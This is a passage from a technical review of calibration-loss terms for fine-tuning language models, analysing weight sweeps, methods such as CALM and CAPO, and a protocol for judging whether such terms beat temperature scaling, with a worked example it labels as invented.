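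Llama3-8B was fine-tuned with each of four calibration-loss weights on ARC-Challenge (1,119 training questions) and the small version of WinoGrande (580). Margin-based smoothing used a margin of 0, so the term penalised any gap between the top logit and the others. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Weight λ | Margin smoothing, ARC-Challenge | Margin smoothing, WinoGrande | Entropy penalty, ARC-Challenge | Entropy penalty, WinoGrande |
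|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.126 | 0.156 | 0.154 | 0.171 |
| 0.075 | 0.089 | 0.120 | 0.157 | 0.187 |
| 0.1 | 0.062 | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.024 |
| 0.125 | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.159 | 0.063 |

Without a calibration term, the ECE was 0.165 on ARC-Challenge and 0.205 on WinoGrande. Temperature scaling lowered it to 0.123 and 0.154.

With margin-based smoothing, the ECE fell with each increase in the smoothing weight on both datasets, and accuracy rose by one or two percentage points over the whole range. The best weight was the largest one tried, so the sweep does not show where smoothing becomes too strong. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method consistently beats temperature scaling, but at a weight of 0.05 it did slightly worse on both datasets.

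The pattern in the figures suggests where the ECE would start to rise again. The published formula sums the top logit's lead over every token in the vocabulary. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so with a weight of 0.1 the term would push the top logit down more than 12,000 times as hard as cross-entropy can push it up, and the model couldn't learn anything. The results make much more sense if the software averages over the vocabulary instead. The loss on a memorised example is then lowest when the top token's probability is almost exactly 1 − λ, as with label smoothing at ε = λ.

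If the model is equally confident on new questions, it will be overconfident by 1 − λ − accuracy. On ARC-Challenge this comes to 0.147, 0.106, 0.084 and 0.052 for the four weights, each 0.02 to 0.03 above the measured ECE. On WinoGrande it is 0.177, 0.144, 0.104 and 0.089, again slightly above the measured values. The weight seems to set the confidence almost directly. If so, the ECE would be lowest at a weight of about 0.15 on ARC-Challenge and 0.2 on WinoGrande, and a weight within 0.05 of the best one would keep average confidence within 0.05 of accuracy.

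Wang and colleagues also used a weight of 0.1 for other models and datasets, which gives a further test. These are their results for Mistral 7B with margin-based smoothing:

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, λ = 0.1 | 0.90 − accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 70.20% | 0.259 | 0.127 | 0.198 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.47% | 0.210 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| WinoGrande (small) | 78.14% | 0.213 | 0.095 | 0.119 |
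| WinoGrande (medium) | 83.35% | 0.155 | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| BoolQ | 89.48% | 0.102 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The same weight lowered the ECE on all five datasets, but it made the model well calibrated only on BoolQ, where accuracy is close to 90%. OpenBookQA would probably need a weight of about 0.23. Any weight within 0.05 of that would be too strong for BoolQ, so no single weight works well for both datasets. The range of good weights for any one dataset is fairly wide, but it shifts with accuracy, as expected from the earlier calculation for label smoothing.

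Wang and colleagues repeated the Llama sweep with a margin of 5 and got similar results. At a weight of 0.125, the ECE was 0.025 on ARC-Challenge and 0.062 on WinoGrande. A margin of 5 hardly changes the penalty, because nearly all of the 128,256 tokens trail the top one by far more than that. The similar results therefore don't show that the margin is easy to choose in general.

Throughout the sweep, the researchers used the probability of the first output token as the confidence, without dividing it by the total probability of the answer letters. Some of the improvement could therefore come from probability shifting to irrelevant tokens.

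### The entropy penalty has a much narrower window

The entropy penalty produced very different results. On ARC-Challenge, it barely helped at three of the four weights but more than halved the ECE at 0.1. It beat temperature scaling at only one weight, the one Wang and colleagues used in their main experiments. They describe CogCalib as robust to its settings but add that the entropy penalty may need finer tuning.

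Random variation could account for some of this. Two settings appear in both the sweep and the main results. With the entropy penalty at 0.1, the ECE on WinoGrande is 0.024 in the sweep and 0.070 in the main results. With margin-based smoothing at 0.1, the ECE on ARC-Challenge is 0.062 in the sweep and 0.042 in the main results. Each figure is an average of three runs. A difference of 0.04 between two weights therefore means little, but the dip on ARC-Challenge is larger, at about 0.085 on both sides.

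The vocabulary offers a better explanation. The earlier formula for the entropy penalty assumed two options. If a memorised answer has probability q and the rest spreads evenly over the other V − 1 tokens, the condition for the lowest loss becomes

λ = 1 / (q ln(q(V − 1) / (1 − q)))

With V = 128,256, the confidence that minimizes the loss is above 0.999 at a weight of 0.05, 0.93 at 0.075, 0.77 at 0.1 and 0.65 at 0.125. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was between 81% and 82%, so the model would go from overconfident by about 0.18 to underconfident by about 0.16. The ECE would be high at the lowest and highest weights and low in between, which is roughly what happened. Training may not have reached this minimum, so testing this explanation would require the model's average confidence at each weight.

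For a model with 80% accuracy, the formula puts confidence within 0.05 of accuracy only when the entropy penalty's weight is between 0.087 and 0.104. The corresponding range for margin-based smoothing is 0.15 to 0.25, about six times as wide. A search over entropy penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 would happen to include a value in the narrower range, but a search over 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 would miss it.

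The weights that Jin and colleagues tested were too small to support their claim that no fixed entropy weight can match their own method, CALM. In their grid search, the fixed penalty did worse than CALM on all four models, but they tried only two weights, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶. The entropy of a prediction over Llama's vocabulary is at most ln 128,256 ≈ 11.8, so the larger weight can change the loss by at most 0.00012. By the formula above, reducing confidence in a memorised answer to 0.90 takes a weight of about 0.08, which is 8,000 times the larger weight they tried. Their baseline is in effect ordinary fine-tuning, and its results don't show how fixed weights in the range that Wang and colleagues tested would perform.

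Their search also included two learning rates, which probably explain most of the variation. For three models trained on general instructions, the search selected 10⁻⁴, and accuracy stayed within two points of the original. For Mistral, it selected 10⁻³, and accuracy dropped sharply. The penalty is too small for softening to have caused that drop.

### Fourteen weights for a batch estimate

Yoon and colleagues used a much wider grid for the ESD term, with 14 values of λ from 0.2 to 10. For each combination of model and dataset, they chose the value with the lowest validation ECE among those that lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 percentage points. In their plots, accuracy eventually declines steadily as λ increases for every method, but the λ at which the decline starts varies with the method and the dataset. They don't report the ECE at each λ, so their search doesn't show how wide the range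 of useful λ values is.

In the selected runs, BERT became well calibrated on SNLI, so at least one weight worked there. RoBERTa lost 1.4 points of accuracy on ANLI, nearly the maximum allowed, and was still badly calibrated. Since the selection rule favoured the lowest ECE, probably none of the 14 weights brought RoBERTa close to calibration on ANLI at an acceptable accuracy. A finer grid wouldn't have helped if no weight could do so.

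They also tuned the internal settings of the two rival terms, trying four kernel widths for MMCE and four degrees of softening for soft-binned ECE. ESD avoids this second search, so it needed 14 settings per dataset, compared with 18 for each rival. The difference was only four because they chose λ first and the internal setting second, whereas trying every combination would have taken 56 settings. The two-step search can miss the best pair if the ideal λ depends on the kernel width, which is likely because both affect how strongly the term responds to an error.

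### Calibration-aware fine-tuning on four models

Jin and colleagues also tuned the weight of calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), the method of Xiao and colleagues that pulls confidence towards the accuracy of each bin. Their version of the loss is

(1 − α) × cross-entropy + α × 0.001 × calibration term

The model was trained on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and tested on TriviaQA. It writes free-form answers, so its confidence in an answer was measured by sampling 20 answers to each of 300 questions and taking the share that had the same meaning. The table shows the ECE for an α of 0.5 and for the best α among 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

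| Model | Untreated | α = 0.5 | Best α | ECE at best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.051 | 0.112 | 0.9 | 0.075 |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.153 | 0.1 | 0.122 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.072 | 0.180 | 0.1 | 0.160 |
| Mistral | 0.074 | 0.087 | 0.5 | 0.087 |
| Average | 0.085 | 0.133 | | 0.111 |

This appears to be strong evidence that the best weight varies between models. However, even with the best weights, the models were worse calibrated on average than with no treatment.

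But the factor of 0.001 makes the calibration term tiny. Relative to cross-entropy, the three values of α give it weights of about 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.009, whereas Xiao and colleagues used a weight of 1. If the term is a squared difference, as in their version, the earlier calculation suggests that it needs a weight above 1 to have any effect on memorised questions. Changing α mostly just rescales cross-entropy, and the AdamW optimiser largely cancels this rescaling because it divides each gradient by its recent average size. All three settings should therefore behave much like ordinary fine-tuning.

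The differences between these results may be mostly noise. With 300 questions, the standard error of accuracy alone is almost 0.03. Binning also biases ECE upward, by an average of about 0.06 for a perfectly calibrated model whose 300 answers are spread evenly over ten bins. The bias is smaller when the answers fall mostly in a few bins, but an ECE of 0.05 on this test still can't be distinguished from perfect calibration. Repeating the experiment at each weight with several seeds would show whether Llama really needs a weight of 0.9 and Vicuna 0.1.

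CFT also did badly in their multiple-choice experiments, where they fixed α at 0.5. After five passes over 2,000 exam questions, the ECE was close to 0.24 for every model. Xiao and colleagues had reported values between 0.024 and 0.065 for the same four model families on similar questions. Xiao co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gap. Results for "calibration-aware fine-tuning" evidently depend heavily on the details of the loss and the training run.

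### How CALM replaces the weight

CALM removes the fixed weight by treating calibration and accuracy as two nested problems, an approach called bilevel optimisation. It adjusts each token's logit with the scale and offset mentioned earlier. A single temperature is the special case in which all the scales are equal and all the offsets are zero. The inner problem is to find the model weights that minimise cross-entropy on the training data, given these adjustments. The outer problem is to find the adjustments that maximise the entropy of predictions on held-out questions, without using the answers.

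Solving this exactly would mean retraining the model for every change in the adjustments, or computing second derivatives for billions of weights. CALM uses an approximation that needs only ordinary gradients. Each round has five steps:

1. Copy the model and train the copy on cross-entropy for 20 steps, keeping the adjustments fixed. The copy gives an estimate of how low the training loss could be.
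2. Subtract the copy's training loss from that of the current model. Jin and colleagues call the difference the residual.
3. Compute two gradients over the model weights and the adjustments together. Moving against the first, g, raises the entropy on held-out questions. Moving against the second, r, lowers the residual.
4. Calculate λ = max(0.5 − (g · r) / |r|², 0).
5. Move against g + λr, using one learning rate for the model weights and another for the adjustments.

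In this method λ multiplies r, the gradient of the training loss, instead of the calibration term, and it changes at every step. Suppose r has length 1. If g · r is 0.6, raising the entropy already lowers the training loss, and λ is 0. If g · r is −0.3, the two goals conflict, and λ is 0.8. Late in training r might be a tenth as long, with g · r at −0.03. Unlike a fixed weight, λ then rises to 3.5, so the training loss keeps its influence even though its gradient has become small.

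The rule is designed so that each small step lowers the residual at a guaranteed rate, because (g + λr) · r is always at least half of |r|². Strictly, this guarantee holds only if the two learning rates are equal. In the settings Jin and colleagues chose for training on general instructions, the rates differ by factors of 10 to 10,000.

In an ablation with less protection for accuracy, Jin and colleagues alternated between the two problems without combining their gradients. After training on general instructions, Mistral answered only 26% of the four-option questions correctly, about the rate expected from guessing, and Llama's accuracy fell from 67% to 40%.

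### What CALM gains, and how reliably

Jin and colleagues trained models on general instructions and tested them on multiple-choice exams. For each model, they searched 12 pairs of learning rates and chose the pair with the lowest ECE among those that kept at least 80% of the original accuracy. They then repeated the chosen setting with three seeds. In the table, the first learning rate is for the model weights and the second is for the adjustments.

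| Model | Learning rates | ECE before | ECE, selected run | ECE, three seeds | Accuracy before | Accuracy, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ | 0.178 | 0.105 | 0.110 ± 0.085 | 66.8% | 61.9% |
| Vicuna | 10⁻³, 10⁻⁵ | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.040 ± 0.002 | 44.7% | 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 | 10⁻³, 10⁻⁴ | 0.112 | 0.088 | 0.089 ± 0.002 | 59.7% | 59.0% |
| Mistral | 10⁻², 10⁻⁶ | 0.335 | 0.082 | 0.149 ± 0.121 | 59.8% | 51.1% |

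The best pair of learning rates was different for each of the four models, and the best rate for the adjustments varied a hundredfold. For Llama and OLMo 2, this rate was the largest value in the grid, so an even larger one might have been better. The learning rates therefore need tuning for each model, just as a weight would.

Across seeds, Vicuna and OLMo 2 improved by about 0.02, which is small but far larger than the variation between runs. Llama and Mistral improved more on average, but their results varied widely. With only three seeds, Llama's average gain of 0.068 is 1.4 times its standard error, and Mistral's gain of 0.186 is 2.7 times. Llama and Mistral used a learning rate of 10⁻² for the model weights, while Vicuna and OLMo 2 used 10⁻³. The search may have picked the higher rate because an unstable setting occasionally produces a very good run. Choosing the lowest of 12 noisy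 results also makes the selected setting look better than it is, which could explain why Mistral's ECE was 0.082 in the selected run but averaged 0.149 in repeat runs.

The ECE and accuracy listed beside the chosen settings exactly match the final test results. If Jin and colleagues used those scores to choose the settings, they tuned CALM on the test questions, and part of its advantage over methods with smaller grids comes from its larger search.

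The scale and offset adjustments may not be responsible for the gain on Mistral. AdamW changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step. Five passes over 48,002 examples in batches of 16 make about 15,000 steps, so at a rate of 10⁻⁶ a scale or offset could move by only about 0.015, too little to change the model's confidence much. But the entropy gradient also acts on the model weights, whose learning rate was 10,000 times higher. If the gain came from changes to those weights, CALM on Mistral was close to an ordinary entropy penalty with an automatically set strength, and comparing it with a fixed penalty of realistic strength would be especially useful.

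Jin and colleagues offer a different account, based on an ablation in which all tokens share one scale and one offset. On Mistral, this version had an ECE of 0.314 and an accuracy of 59.9%, while the full method had an ECE of 0.082 and an accuracy of 51.6%. They conclude that errors differ between answer options, which one shared scale can't correct. But each figure comes from a single run, and the ECE difference of 0.23 isn't large for a model whose results have a standard deviation of 0.12.

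With exam questions as the training data instead, CALM raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points and reduced the ECE of all four models, to 0.175 for Llama, 0.038 for Vicuna, 0.086 for OLMo 2 and 0.253 for Mistral. Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than CALM on every model. A form of label smoothing also gave a lower ECE than CALM on every model except Vicuna. It needs no weight, because it sets each example's ε to 1 minus the accuracy in its confidence bin. With one learning rate and no search, its ECE was 0.050 for Llama, 0.065 for Vicuna, 0.051 for OLMo 2 and 0.190 for Mistral.

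That smoothing lowered the models' average accuracy on five general tests of reasoning and common sense by 14 to 16 percentage points. With CALM, average accuracy stayed within a point of the original. After training on general instructions, however, CALM lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.8 points and Mistral's by 2.1. A sweep that records only ECE and accuracy on the target task would miss such losses, so the search for a weight should include a general test.

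On free-form answers, CALM had an average ECE of 0.067, compared with 0.085 for the untreated models. Nearly all of the improvement came from Vicuna and Mistral; the ECE of Llama and OLMo 2 changed by no more than 0.002. For Vicuna, the fine-tuning run with the negligible entropy penalty had a lower ECE than CALM (0.076 against 0.111). Jin and colleagues say they gave CFT a tuning budget comparable to CALM's, but they tried three settings for CFT and list grids of 12 and 6 settings for CALM.

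The search also takes a lot of compute. One CALM run takes about two hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and uses 38 GB of memory because it keeps a second copy of the model. Testing twelve settings therefore takes about a day per model, and using three seeds for each setting would take about three days.

### Evidence that the settings matter less

Some calibration losses should be less sensitive to their weight. *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) adds to cross-entropy the absolute difference between a batch's accuracy and its average confidence. By the earlier calculation, every weight above 1/accuracy gives the same optimum with this loss term, as long as accuracy is measured on examples that aren't used for cross-entropy. Liang and colleagues measured it on the training batches, so their setup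 didn't meet this condition.

Liang and colleagues tested four image networks on each of four medical datasets. The term lowered the average ECE from 0.101 to 0.035 and improved 14 of the 16 combinations. That is a good record across varied tasks, but it doesn't show that one weight suits every task. The researchers list having to select a weight for each model as a drawback of their method. They also describe the entropy penalty as very sensitive to its weight, which agrees with the language-model results above.

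In another image study from the same year, *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, Tomani and Buettner (2020) added two terms to cross-entropy, each with its own weight. One spreads probability evenly over the wrong classes. The other reduces calibration error on images that the method has altered slightly to make them harder to classify. They tested the trained networks on nine kinds of distortion that training hadn't included. Averaged over these, the ECE on handwritten digits was 0.082, against 0.243 for a standard network, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was 0.127 against 0.329. One choice of weights therefore improved average calibration across many changes to the input. These results don't measure how far the weights themselves can change, and testing that takes more runs with two weights than with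 one, since four values of each give 16 combinations.

More recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, report that their method, CAPO, is not very sensitive to its settings. It has no λ at all. Standard training with verifiable rewards treats all right responses to a question alike, and all wrong ones. CAPO compares them in pairs and pushes hardest on pairs in which the model is more confident in the wrong response. If d is the right response's lead in average log-probability per token, the strength of the push is proportional to

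σ(−d / τ)

where τ controls how sharply the method distinguishes between pairs. CAPO also ignores right responses that the starting model finds very unlikely, which may be lucky guesses, and wrong ones that it finds very likely, which may contain only a small slip.

The researchers trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on 20,000 mathematics problems. They measured calibration by the AUC, the probability that a right response gets higher confidence than a wrong response to the same question. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.78 with the method and 0.63 with standard training, and the 7-billion-parameter model had 0.79 and 0.54. Accuracy was similar or better with the method. Results changed little when the researchers changed τ from 0.6 to 0.4 or 1.0, or when they narrowed the range of responses that the method keeps.

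The experiments cover only three values of τ, and the training signal differs little between them. A pair in which the right response trails by 0.2 gets a signal e^(0.2/τ) times as strong as a pair in which it leads by 0.2. This ratio is 1.65 at τ = 0.4, 1.40 at 0.6 and 1.22 at 1.0, so all three settings favour the misranked pair moderately. A τ of 0.05 would raise the ratio to 55, and a very large τ would bring it close to 1, removing the distinction between pairs that makes CAPO different from standard training.

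Like the prediction-rejection ratio, the AUC measures only how well confidence ranks responses, so it can't detect overconfidence. The ECE could therefore vary a lot across a sweep in which the AUC barely changes, and someone who needs probabilities that match frequencies would have to repeat the sweep with the ECE.

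## Judging whether the added term helped

A calibration term is worth its training runs only if it produces better probabilities than ordinary training followed by rescaling.

### A test protocol

1. **Divide the labelled questions into four sets.** Train on one set, and use another to fit a T for each candidate λ. Compare the rescaled candidates on a third set, and keep the fourth for the final test. A λ chosen on the test questions partly fits their accidents, so its score there is too good. Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, for example, chose the strength of each confidence penalty by its ECE on the test data. If labels are scarce, one set can serve for both λ and T, because a single number hardly overfits, but the test set has to stay separate.

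2. **Include λ = 0**, with the same data, number of steps and optimiser. Fine-tuning changes calibration by itself. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, it gave the lowest ECE without any calibration term, and a comparison with only the original model would credit such a gain to the term.

3. **Space the weights by factors**, for example 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, because even the right order of magnitude depends on the formula and the vocabulary. If the best value is at an edge, extend the grid. Wang, Feng and Zhang's best label smoothing was 0.09 on two of four datasets, and 0.09 was the largest value they tried. Then add finer steps around the best value, since the useful range can be narrower than a factor of three, as it was for the entropy penalty.

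4. **Give every method the same number of settings to try.** Suppose all settings are equally good and ECE varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 12 runs will look 0.033 better than average, but the best of three only 0.017. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, tried 30 random configurations of each method on every split of their tabular data.

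5. **Retrain the chosen setting with several new seeds**, and report the average and the spread. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, only 90 of the 216 changes after fine-tuning were statistically significant.

6. **Test on a second domain without refitting λ or T.** This gives the term its best chance. *ACLS* (2023), which proposes a form of label smoothing, objects that rescaling after training assumes the test data resemble the data used for fitting. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, agrees that such rescaling doesn't by itself make a model robust to unfamiliar inputs. A calibration term might do better there, but that needs testing too.

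Results for each domain should also stay separate, because opposite errors can cancel when domains are combined, as in the earlier mixture of two domains. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated artificial data in which the model's log-odds were 1 too high in one of three clusters and 1 too low in another, yet the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect.

### Why ECE is a poor guide to λ

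The ECE can fall because a model has lost information. In the extreme case, mentioned earlier, the model gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) tried this on an image classifier, using 10,000 images to fit each correction and 40,000 to test it.

| Correction | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
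|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 |
| Fitted temperature | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 |

The useless correction wins easily when judged by accuracy and ECE. Its log loss is high partly because Chidambaram and Ge made the arbitrary choice to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other 999 classes. But their warning applies widely, because calibration papers often report accuracy and ECE as their main or only results.

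Softening terms move a model in the same direction, and a search that minimises ECE can select a model that makes more mistakes. On 20 Newsgroups, a text classification dataset, Wang, Feng and Zhang found that focal loss cut ECE from 0.208 to 0.038 while accuracy fell from 73% to 59%. *h-calibration* (2025) lists lost accuracy among the drawbacks of training-time methods, along with conflicting reports on whether they work.

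A good method can also score badly on ECE. In *JUCAL* (2026), calibrating several models separately and then pooling their predictions came second overall on the other metrics but was among the worst on ECE.

ECE also depends on the number of bins. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a confidence of 0.81 and gets 91 right, then answers another 100 with a confidence of 0.89 and gets 79 right. With ten bins of equal width, all 200 answers fall into the same bin. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the ECE is 0.10. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) examined how binning affects the ranking of methods, among other problems, and concluded that ECE can't properly evaluate recalibration methods.

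Adding bins is a poor solution because it increases the upward bias described earlier. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) traces this bias to calculating the bin accuracies on the test questions and recommends estimating them on other data.

Finally, a small test can't reliably detect small differences. With 300 questions and 70% accuracy, the standard error of accuracy is about 0.026, which is larger than CATTO's lead over binary cross-entropy on any dataset. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take 8,400 questions. Testing both models on the same questions helps, because some of the noise is shared and cancels in the difference.

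### Splitting the log loss

Log loss avoids the bins and penalises lost information, but it mixes two things that need separating. Take all the answers to which a model gives confidence v, and let r be the fraction of them that are right. If we score only right against wrong, their average loss is the entropy of r plus the KL divergence between r and v, as in the earlier proof that cross-entropy is proper. Averaged over all confidence levels, this gives

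log loss = calibration error + refinement error

The calibration error in this equation is the loss that ideal recalibration would remove, and the refinement error is the loss that would remain. Refinement error is low when a model's confidence separates questions it nearly always gets right from questions it often gets wrong. Berta and colleagues prove more generally that, for any number of classes and any proper loss, the refinement error is the lowest loss that any function of the model's outputs can reach.

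For the hundred answers in the opening example, recalibration lowered the log loss from 0.661 to 0.576, so the calibration error is about 0.086, or 13% of the original loss. Dividing the log-odds of the confidences by a single temperature of 2.1 removes almost all of this error.

Suppose a second model is also right 70% of the time but gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Its calibration error is zero and its log loss is 0.611, all of it refinement error. Before rescaling, this uninformative model has lower ECE and log loss than the original. After rescaling, the original model has the lower log loss, 0.576 against 0.611. Choosing λ by raw log loss can therefore also favour a term that discards information.

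Each model should have its own fitted temperature before the comparison. If neither model is rescaled, the added term gets credit for a correction that temperature scaling could have made. Rescaling only the λ = 0 model puts the term at a disadvantage. A single temperature can't correct every pattern of calibration error, so the loss after scaling usually slightly overestimates the refinement error. It is still the loss that users who plan to fit a temperature would get.

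Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, go further and argue that calibration metrics should not be used to compare systems. In their view, the system with the lower proper score has the better probabilities whatever its calibration error, and calibration metrics are useful only during development, to find out whether a system needs recalibrating. That is right for choosing λ, because λ is chosen during development, when the probabilities can still be rescaled. But someone who has to use a finished model's probabilities as they are still needs to know whether answers given a probability of 0.90 are correct about 90% of the time.

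### Experiments that rescaled both models

In *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024), Guo, Ross and colleagues trained image classifiers for 800 epochs with and without label smoothing (ε = 0.05). Wang, Feng and Zhang made a similar comparison in 2021 on three image datasets and 20 Newsgroups, with five runs of each method. The table shows the ECE from both studies.

| Study | Dataset | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Cross-entropy, rescaled | Label smoothing, rescaled |
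|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | SVHN | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| 2021 | CIFAR-10 | 0.064 | 0.027 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 2021 | CIFAR-100 | 0.195 | 0.023 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 2021 | 20 Newsgroups | 0.208 | 0.059 | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 2024 | CIFAR-100 | 0.099 | 0.067 | 0.056 | 0.065 |
| 2024 | STL-10 | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.013 | 0.021 |

Label smoothing had the lower ECE in six of the seven rows before rescaling and in none afterwards. In most rows, rescaling hardly helped the smoothed models, because smoothing had already brought their average confidence close to their accuracy.

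Wang, Feng and Zhang also tested focal loss and a penalty on the size of the logits. After rescaling, plain cross-entropy had a lower average ECE in 11 of their 12 comparisons, although a few of the differences were within the noise. The exception was on 20 Newsgroups, where the logit penalty had an ECE of 0.027 and cross-entropy had 0.031.

They had chosen each penalty's strength by its ECE before rescaling, and a weaker penalty might have given a lower ECE after rescaling. To check this for label smoothing, they tracked the ECE at the best possible temperature throughout training, for five values of ε. More smoothing generally raised this ECE.

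They argue that this happens because the penalties erase differences between easy and hard examples. For each training image, they recorded when the network began to classify it correctly every time. Under cross-entropy, the top logits covered a wide range, and images learned early were distinguishable from those learned late. Label smoothing and the logit penalty squeezed the logits into a narrow range where early and late images overlapped, and no temperature can separate them.

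This suggests trying a loss that encourages more confidence. Wang, Feng and Zhang multiplied the cross-entropy by (1 + q)^γ, where q is the probability of the right class, so that training puts more weight on examples the network already predicts well. In most cases this increased the ECE before temperature scaling. After temperature scaling, the ECE was lower than with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on SVHN. On 20 Newsgroups, mild focal loss gave the best result. So no single loss was best for every dataset, even after temperature scaling.

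Berta and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the question of when to stop training. When accuracy keeps improving after the held-out loss starts to rise, as in the CIFAR-100 network described earlier, stopping at the lowest loss is a compromise between the two errors. They propose a method called "refine, then calibrate", which fits a temperature on the validation data after each pass and keeps the checkpoint with the lowest loss after scaling.

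Berta and colleagues trained two image networks ten times on each of three datasets. Adding a temperature to the usual checkpoint clearly lowered the test log loss, and choosing the checkpoint by its rescaled loss lowered it further. On 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, rescaling and the new stopping rule helped in most cases, but results on smaller datasets were less clear. For anyone who will fit a temperature after fine-tuning, the held-out loss after scaling is therefore the better one to watch, and it may reach its minimum later than the raw loss. Berta and colleagues suggest choosing other training settings in the same way, and λ is one of them.

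None of these experiments used a large language model, and the two label-smoothing studies report mainly ECE, which is least reliable for the small differences that remain after rescaling. Some evidence does favor an added term. Yoon and colleagues got a slightly lower ECE from ESD with a temperature than from a temperature alone, though accuracy was slightly lower. The evidence against added terms therefore justifies making rescaled cross-entropy the default, but it doesn't rule out a term that does better in a proper test.

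### Ranking answers for abstention

A system that accepts only its most confident answers and passes the other questions to a person needs to rank right answers above wrong ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions and state its confidence. RLCR rewards correct answers and subtracts a Brier score for the stated confidence. Their own method, RLSR, rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, both more strongly the higher an answer's confidence ranks in a large batch.

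After training on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, RLCR had an ECE of 0.05 and RLSR had 0.24. But among the 10% of answers in which each model was most confident, 66.0% of RLSR's were right and only 53.5% of RLCR's. Luo, Wu and colleagues also found that RLCR's average confidence was 0.45 on questions that all the trained models got right and 0.39 on questions they all got wrong, while RLSR's was 0.89 and 0.52. RLCR was well calibrated largely because it stated similar, moderate confidence everywhere.

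Their medical test, with the 75% accuracy target mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence. With thresholds chosen on validation questions, RLCR missed the target on the test questions, at 72.2%, and RLSR met it, at 78.9%. But the two methods accepted only about 18 and 38 answers to the 1,273 questions (1.4% and 3.0%), so chance could easily explain both results.

Softening penalties can also damage the ranking. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) measured this with the AUC. For one network on CIFAR-10, label smoothing lowered the AUC from 0.91 to 0.76, while the ECE improved from 0.048 to 0.039 and even the Brier score improved slightly. On newly collected images of the same kind, the ECE fell from 0.113 to 0.068 and the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77. The damage was much smaller on ImageNet, which the network hadn't memorised.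 *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that most methods for improving confidence estimates made wrong answers harder to detect.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take the opposite view and consider ranking scores less useful for deployment, because they don't measure whether the confidence values are accurate. Which measure matters depends on how a system sets its threshold. Only the ranking matters if the system passes the least confident 20% of answers to a person, but the values matter as well if it accepts any answer with an estimated chance of error below 10%. Ranking still deserves priority during training, since adjusting the temperature afterwards can usually correct the values but can't do much to improve the ranking.

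### A worked decision

Suppose a team has followed the protocol and has to decide whether to keep a calibration term. Its test set contains 2,000 questions with two options each. The model trained with λ = 0 gives half the questions a confidence of 0.99 and gets 91% of them right, and gives the other half 0.80 and gets 65% right. The best model with the term has λ = 0.3. Its confidences are 0.84 and 0.80, with accuracies of 83% and 74%. **All figures in this example are invented.**

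| Invented result | λ = 0 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| ECE before rescaling | 0.115 | 0.035 |
| Log loss before rescaling | 0.566 | 0.520 |
| T fitted on separate questions | 2.10 | 1.15 |
| ECE after rescaling | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Log loss after rescaling | 0.475 | 0.516 |
| Log loss in a second domain, same T | 0.597 | 0.628 |

Before rescaling, the term seems to have worked, since it cut the ECE by more than two thirds and lowered the log loss without reducing accuracy. After rescaling, the λ = 0 model's log loss is 0.041 lower. If the difference between the two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.4 across questions, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.4 / √2,000, or 0.009, so the gap is more than four times the standard error due to the choice of questions. This example assumes that new seeds give the same order.

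The team should drop the term and deploy the λ = 0 model with T = 2.10. The term did not clearly do better on the second domain. If it had, it might have been worth keeping for questions on which the team had no labels to refit T.

The choice also affects how many questions the software can answer without a person. If it accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.85, the rescaled λ = 0 model answers half the questions in the first domain and gets 91% of those right. The confidence of the rescaled model with the term never exceeds 0.81, so the software passes every question to a person.
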